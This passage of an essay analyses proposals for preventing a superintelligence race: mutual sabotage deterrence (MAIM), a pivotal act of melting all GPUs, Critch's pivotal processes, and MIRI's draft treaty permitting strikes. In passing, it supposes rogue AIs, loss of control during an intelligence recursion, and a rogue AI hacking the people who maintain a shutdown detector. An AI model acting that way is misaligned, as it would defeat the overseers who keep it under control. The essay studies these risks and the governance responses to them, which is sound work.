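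The two sides disagree about when the aggression begins. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that people currently regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as completely unacceptable. They argue that for MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating large training runs or data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. They may be right, but anyone who sabotages a project before views change will look like an aggressor rather than someone acting in self-defence.

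International law makes the self-defence argument harder still. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how soon a threatened state may act, but a training run is much further from an armed attack than an army massing at the border. Governments condemned past strikes on nuclear programmes even though everybody understood what nuclear weapons could do. A government defending a strike on an AI project would first have to convince them that the project was a weapon.

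The argument could also apply to whoever carries out a pivotal act. A company or state that can disable every GPU has presumably built the kind of AI that MAIM is supposed to prevent. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, it became the aggressor when it built that AI, and its rivals would have been defending themselves if they had destroyed its data centres first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have good reason to worry about a state attempting an intelligence recursion, because they too would suffer if it lost control. The company or state could reply that it wanted the AI only to stop more dangerous people, but every participant in an AI race can say that.

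### Lines that both sides can see

Advance warning makes an attack less alarming only if the target can tell what provoked it. In nuclear deterrence, everybody knows what counts as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent event in AI development. If the United States approaches superintelligence gradually, China has no obvious point at which to say the United States has gone too far.

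MIRI considers using an intelligence recursion as the red line, but thinks it comes dangerously late. A project might move from acceptable work, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive military advantage before anyone could respond. An earlier line would be hard to define, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research. A foreign government also has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when even the developers struggle to predict them before training and can extend them considerably afterward.

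Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack anything called "AGI" would be useless, but think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If those failed, the first mild acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

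This is a reasonable account of how to frighten a rival, but a less promising way to avoid looking aggressive. A government that first learns of the rule when its computers are sabotaged will probably think the attacker made it up afterwards, and other countries will have no published text to settle the argument. Schelling's preference for boundaries that both enemies can recognise also applies here. A rule covering "all GPUs" is harsh, but it can be applied without debating whether a particular chip was close enough to superintelligence.

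Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a precise line is of little use if nobody can see who has crossed it. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and start sabotaging Chinese projects. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because counting chips won't necessarily reveal a new algorithm or model design. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals.

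Arnold thinks these uncertainties could lead to a race to strike first. Each side knows the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack before the other becomes suspicious. Spying might reassure them, but spies could also steal what they find and help their own side catch up. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced, and if its rival found out, even honest reports would become hard to believe.

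Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but needs a credible threat to get the inspections. The state could get around this by threatening harmless AI projects, or property unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. MIRI describes this as blackmail, which the rival would have reason to resist. A state that meant to threaten only the most dangerous projects would then also be threatening harmless targets in order to find them.

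### Threats that rivals believe

Rivals also have to believe the threat, or the attack will surprise them as much as one without warning. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target country could deter the strikes. In 2018, the American government announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China would have to decide whether stopping an American AI project was worth that risk.

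Gentler sabotage would be easier to threaten but might not achieve much. Developers keep earlier copies of a model in training and can restore one from before the damage. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Teams playing the United States and China in two tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides carried on more slowly. MIRI's writer had yet to see an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

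If sabotage only delays a project that promises world domination, a determined government may accept the delay. MIRI argues that to deter such a government, others would have to threaten punishment beyond the project itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect a similar shift in *Against racing to AGI* if developers learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. In both cases, the threat expands from a few computers to things that any government would fight to protect.

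Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics underestimate how fragile AI development is. Advanced data centres are too large and give off too much heat to fit easily underground, security at most AI labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They also think MAIM could help even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might choose less risky methods.

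Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later returned to the question with the political scientist Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They doubt that policymakers would go to war over something many policymakers dismiss as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AIs were plainly improving themselves at great speed.

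A threat to destroy data centres may therefore sound like a bluff for years and then suddenly become believable. By then, a government may have invested so much in AI, and have so much to gain from finishing, that it would rather fight than stop. Announcing a GPU act in advance would raise the same difficulty. Few governments would take notice if the act weren't yet possible, and if it clearly were, the announcement would itself reveal the ability they feared.

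### Protection against the threat

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, he would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, most importantly, resilience: hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, hardening it against attack and keeping spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

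Supporters of MAIM would see the same precautions as a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its AI development while ignoring milder sabotage and requests for talks, others will have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. Mazarr's bunkers would reassure a government that feared a surprise attack but alarm one that feared a secret superintelligence. A warning makes this security dilemma worse because it gives every owner of AI chips an innocent reason to hide them.

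Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If it does, no state gets a sudden chance to dominate, and nobody needs to strike to prevent it. Advocates of a pivotal act assume nearly the opposite, that one careless project could kill everyone and that someone will be able to stop all the others at once. If governments made the promises Mazarr proposes and an American company then melted the world's GPUs, the act would probably look worse than if nobody had promised anything, because China would see it as a broken pledge whether or not the White House had known about it.

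MIRI prefers to keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these far more easily than they can monitor a model's abilities. MIRI admits that the world would have to wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI. Yudkowsky proposed an enforced limit of this kind in *Time* magazine in 2023. Countries would agree to stop frontier AI development, and the signatories should, in his words, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Unlike the GPU example, this would be a publicly agreed rule, and governments that signed it would know in advance what enforcement meant.

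### Critch's pivotal process

Critch also wants many parties to take part. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepts that humanity may need a large change of direction and objects only to a single person, institution or AI making the whole change. For example, the devices in his "AI immune system" would shut down rogue AIs with electromagnetic pulses. It would be a pivotal act for one institution to impose them on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the devices and installed them in their own jurisdictions, even though the result might be identical.

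Observers care more about how the result was reached than about the result itself, which is the same either way. A government that installs the devices itself can inspect, delay or refuse them. Critch claims that such a process would be safer to attempt and would alarm fewer people, but not that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices as part of a broader complaint that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He called whoever would be in charge a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether it planned to kill political leaders who stood in the way. He wanted Critch to describe the enforcement so that people could compare it fairly with burning all GPUs. He did not say that Critch wanted a dictatorship or killings.

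A commenter who worked on hardware and software systems made a similar point about the devices. As far as the commenter knew, a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs an explosive warhead, so the "immune system" might in practice fire missiles. A false alarm would then launch a missile, which could be "awkward" if the launcher were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia. The commenter suggested that a human should review every alert before the system acted.

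Another participant worried that the detector would shut down harmless computers if it was too sensitive and could miss a rogue AI if it was not sensitive enough. Keeping it accurate would probably require frequent updates, and a rogue AI could try to hack the people who wrote them. Governments that agreed to install the detector would therefore have to keep trusting whoever maintained it.

These objections limit Critch's distinction but don't erase it. Countries that take part would have consented to the force, but countries that refuse would still experience it as an attack. Suppose thirty governments install the devices and use one against a data centre in a country that never joined. Being overruled by thirty governments instead of one may make resistance more hopeless for that country without making the attack any less hostile.

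Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to the suggestion that people should shun pivotal acts. He expected extra participants and steps to slow down the most careful groups when they had the least time to spare. He compared this to the ban on Covid-19 testing in the United States early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that tests could do but led to much more harm overall. He estimated that, if the future is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. The commenter he was arguing with guessed about the same for pivotal acts as people usually imagine them. Neither explained how he reached his number, and they seemed to disagree mainly about whether AI would advance smoothly or in a sudden jump.

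Another participant thought the disagreement would hardly matter, because a laboratory with an aligned AI could ask it whether to act alone and would follow its advice. That might settle the question inside the laboratory, but a foreign government would learn only that an AI it couldn't examine had recommended destroying its property.

### An agreement that permits force

Belfield, the commenter who defended arms control in reply to Soares, favoured reaching an agreement before anyone deployed the AI. The timing greatly affects what a signature means, because a government that refuses before deployment still has its chips and can bargain over who will control the AI and when the halt will end. If it signs after its chips have melted, it may only have given up. If Bensinger is right about how little time AI will leave, even a quick negotiation would barely finish in time.

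In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would limit the size of AI training runs and allow monitoring of large clusters of chips. If credible evidence shows that anyone, member or not, is trying to build a superintelligence, a member state may take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

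Several provisions are meant to keep such force from counting as aggression. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every member. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state must first try measures such as sanctions. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. It must publish what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. In return, the other members agree not to treat an action that meets these requirements as aggression and not to retaliate for it. The treaty's governing bodies review the action afterwards.

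The published statement may be the most useful of these for observers, because they could compare the damage with a list and complain as soon as the attacker went beyond it. In the GPU example, they have to work out the limits from the damage. The ban on regime change also addresses the fear of regime change, which the two American campaigns against Iran would justify. The ban would bind a state's future leaders no more firmly than other promises do, but a state that broke it would be defying every other member as well as its victim.

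Treaty inspections could also ease the circularity in MAIM, since members would accept them from the start rather than only under threat. But the state that acts would still have to judge the evidence, often in a hurry, and the review would come after the strike. A government whose data centre was destroyed by mistake might get compensation, but in the meantime it would probably still regard the strike as an attack.

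The draft works best against a member that cheats. That member agreed to the rule before anyone knew who would break it, so it cannot easily claim later that the rule was invented to harm it. A country that never joined can make that claim. Under ordinary treaty law, other states cannot sign away its rights, and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. The members may promise each other not to call a strike on that country aggression, but their promise does not bind the country itself. If China stayed out, such a promise between the United States and European countries would count for little in Beijing.

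### What notice costs

Advance notice can make an act both easier to accept and easier to defeat, as the earlier inequality for resistance, (1 − p) × s × L > C, shows. The loss L is still 100 and the cost C is still 10. If, after a surprise act, the government's trust in the author, p, is 0.6 and its chance of resisting successfully, s, is 0.2, the left-hand side is 8, so the government does not resist.

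Suppose the author gives a year's notice and explains itself well enough to raise p to 0.8. The government uses the year to hide chips and prepare its forces, which raises s to 0.6. The left-hand side is now 12, so the government resists, even though it trusts the author more than it would have after a surprise. In this example, notice prevents a fight only if the government's preparation leaves s at or below 0.5.

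The outcome changes if the author also persuades the government that it needs the halt. Suppose the halt is worth 50 to the government when the author is benign. The government would then expect to lose 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24 by breaking the halt. That is twice what it would gain from resisting, so it leaves the author alone. A warning that contains only a threat may therefore be worse than silence, but the threat could be almost unnecessary if the warning also convinces the government that it needs the halt.

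Advance warning could also make the act less minimal. Owners who expected to lose their GPUs would move some into private homes, hospitals or military bases. Whoever carried out the act would then have to search those places or let some chips survive. If the act came as a surprise, most of the chips would still be in large, known data centres, and destroying them there would be less intrusive.

Governments that are asked for permission can refuse. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 0.8 chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only about 13% of the time. Asking just the United States and China would raise the chance to 64%, but the other seven would then find out that those two had agreed to the loss of the seven's chips without asking them. The governments that were asked might also seize the AI or start their own projects. Announcing a general rule without a date,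 like the one in MAIM, would give governments less precise information about when to strike first, though they would still know whom to watch.

Whether advance notice is worth these drawbacks depends on how the other side can respond. A warning such as "stop this kind of research and we will leave you alone" gives the target an alternative to preparing for a fight. Notice of a plan to melt every GPU on Earth gives no such alternative, unless those planning it would also accept a monitored shutdown in which owners kept their chips. Their willingness to accept this would be some evidence of good intent, because a power-seeker would usually prefer its rivals to have no chips to switch back on.

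### Whether an authorised act is still unilateral

Permission makes no difference to whether an act is pivotal under Arbital's definition, which concerns the act's effect on humanity's prospects. Melted chips are useless whether or not a treaty authorized melting them. But permission can matter a great deal to whether the act is unilateral, because that depends on who decides. If the United States, China and most other governments voted for a halt and asked one laboratory's AI to enforce it, the laboratory would be carrying out their decision.

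Critch's terms do not quite fit this case, because a single AI would do all the work, as in a pivotal act, but many institutions would have chosen it, as in a pivotal process. Observers would want to know whether those institutions could have refused and whether they can still stop the AI. If governments approved the halt after seeing that the laboratory could impose it anyway, their approval would resemble that of a country that signs an agreement after losing its chips. The laboratory would be closer to a contractor than an aggressor if governments had agreed on the rule first, then commissioned an AI to enforce it and kept the means to stop it.

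A government outside the agreement would see less of a difference. It would still lose its chips because of a decision it had no part in, and it would face a coalition that included some of the states it might have asked for help. It might well think that the members had good motives, and even that they were right about AI, but it would still have good reason to call the act unilateral, since only others had consented.
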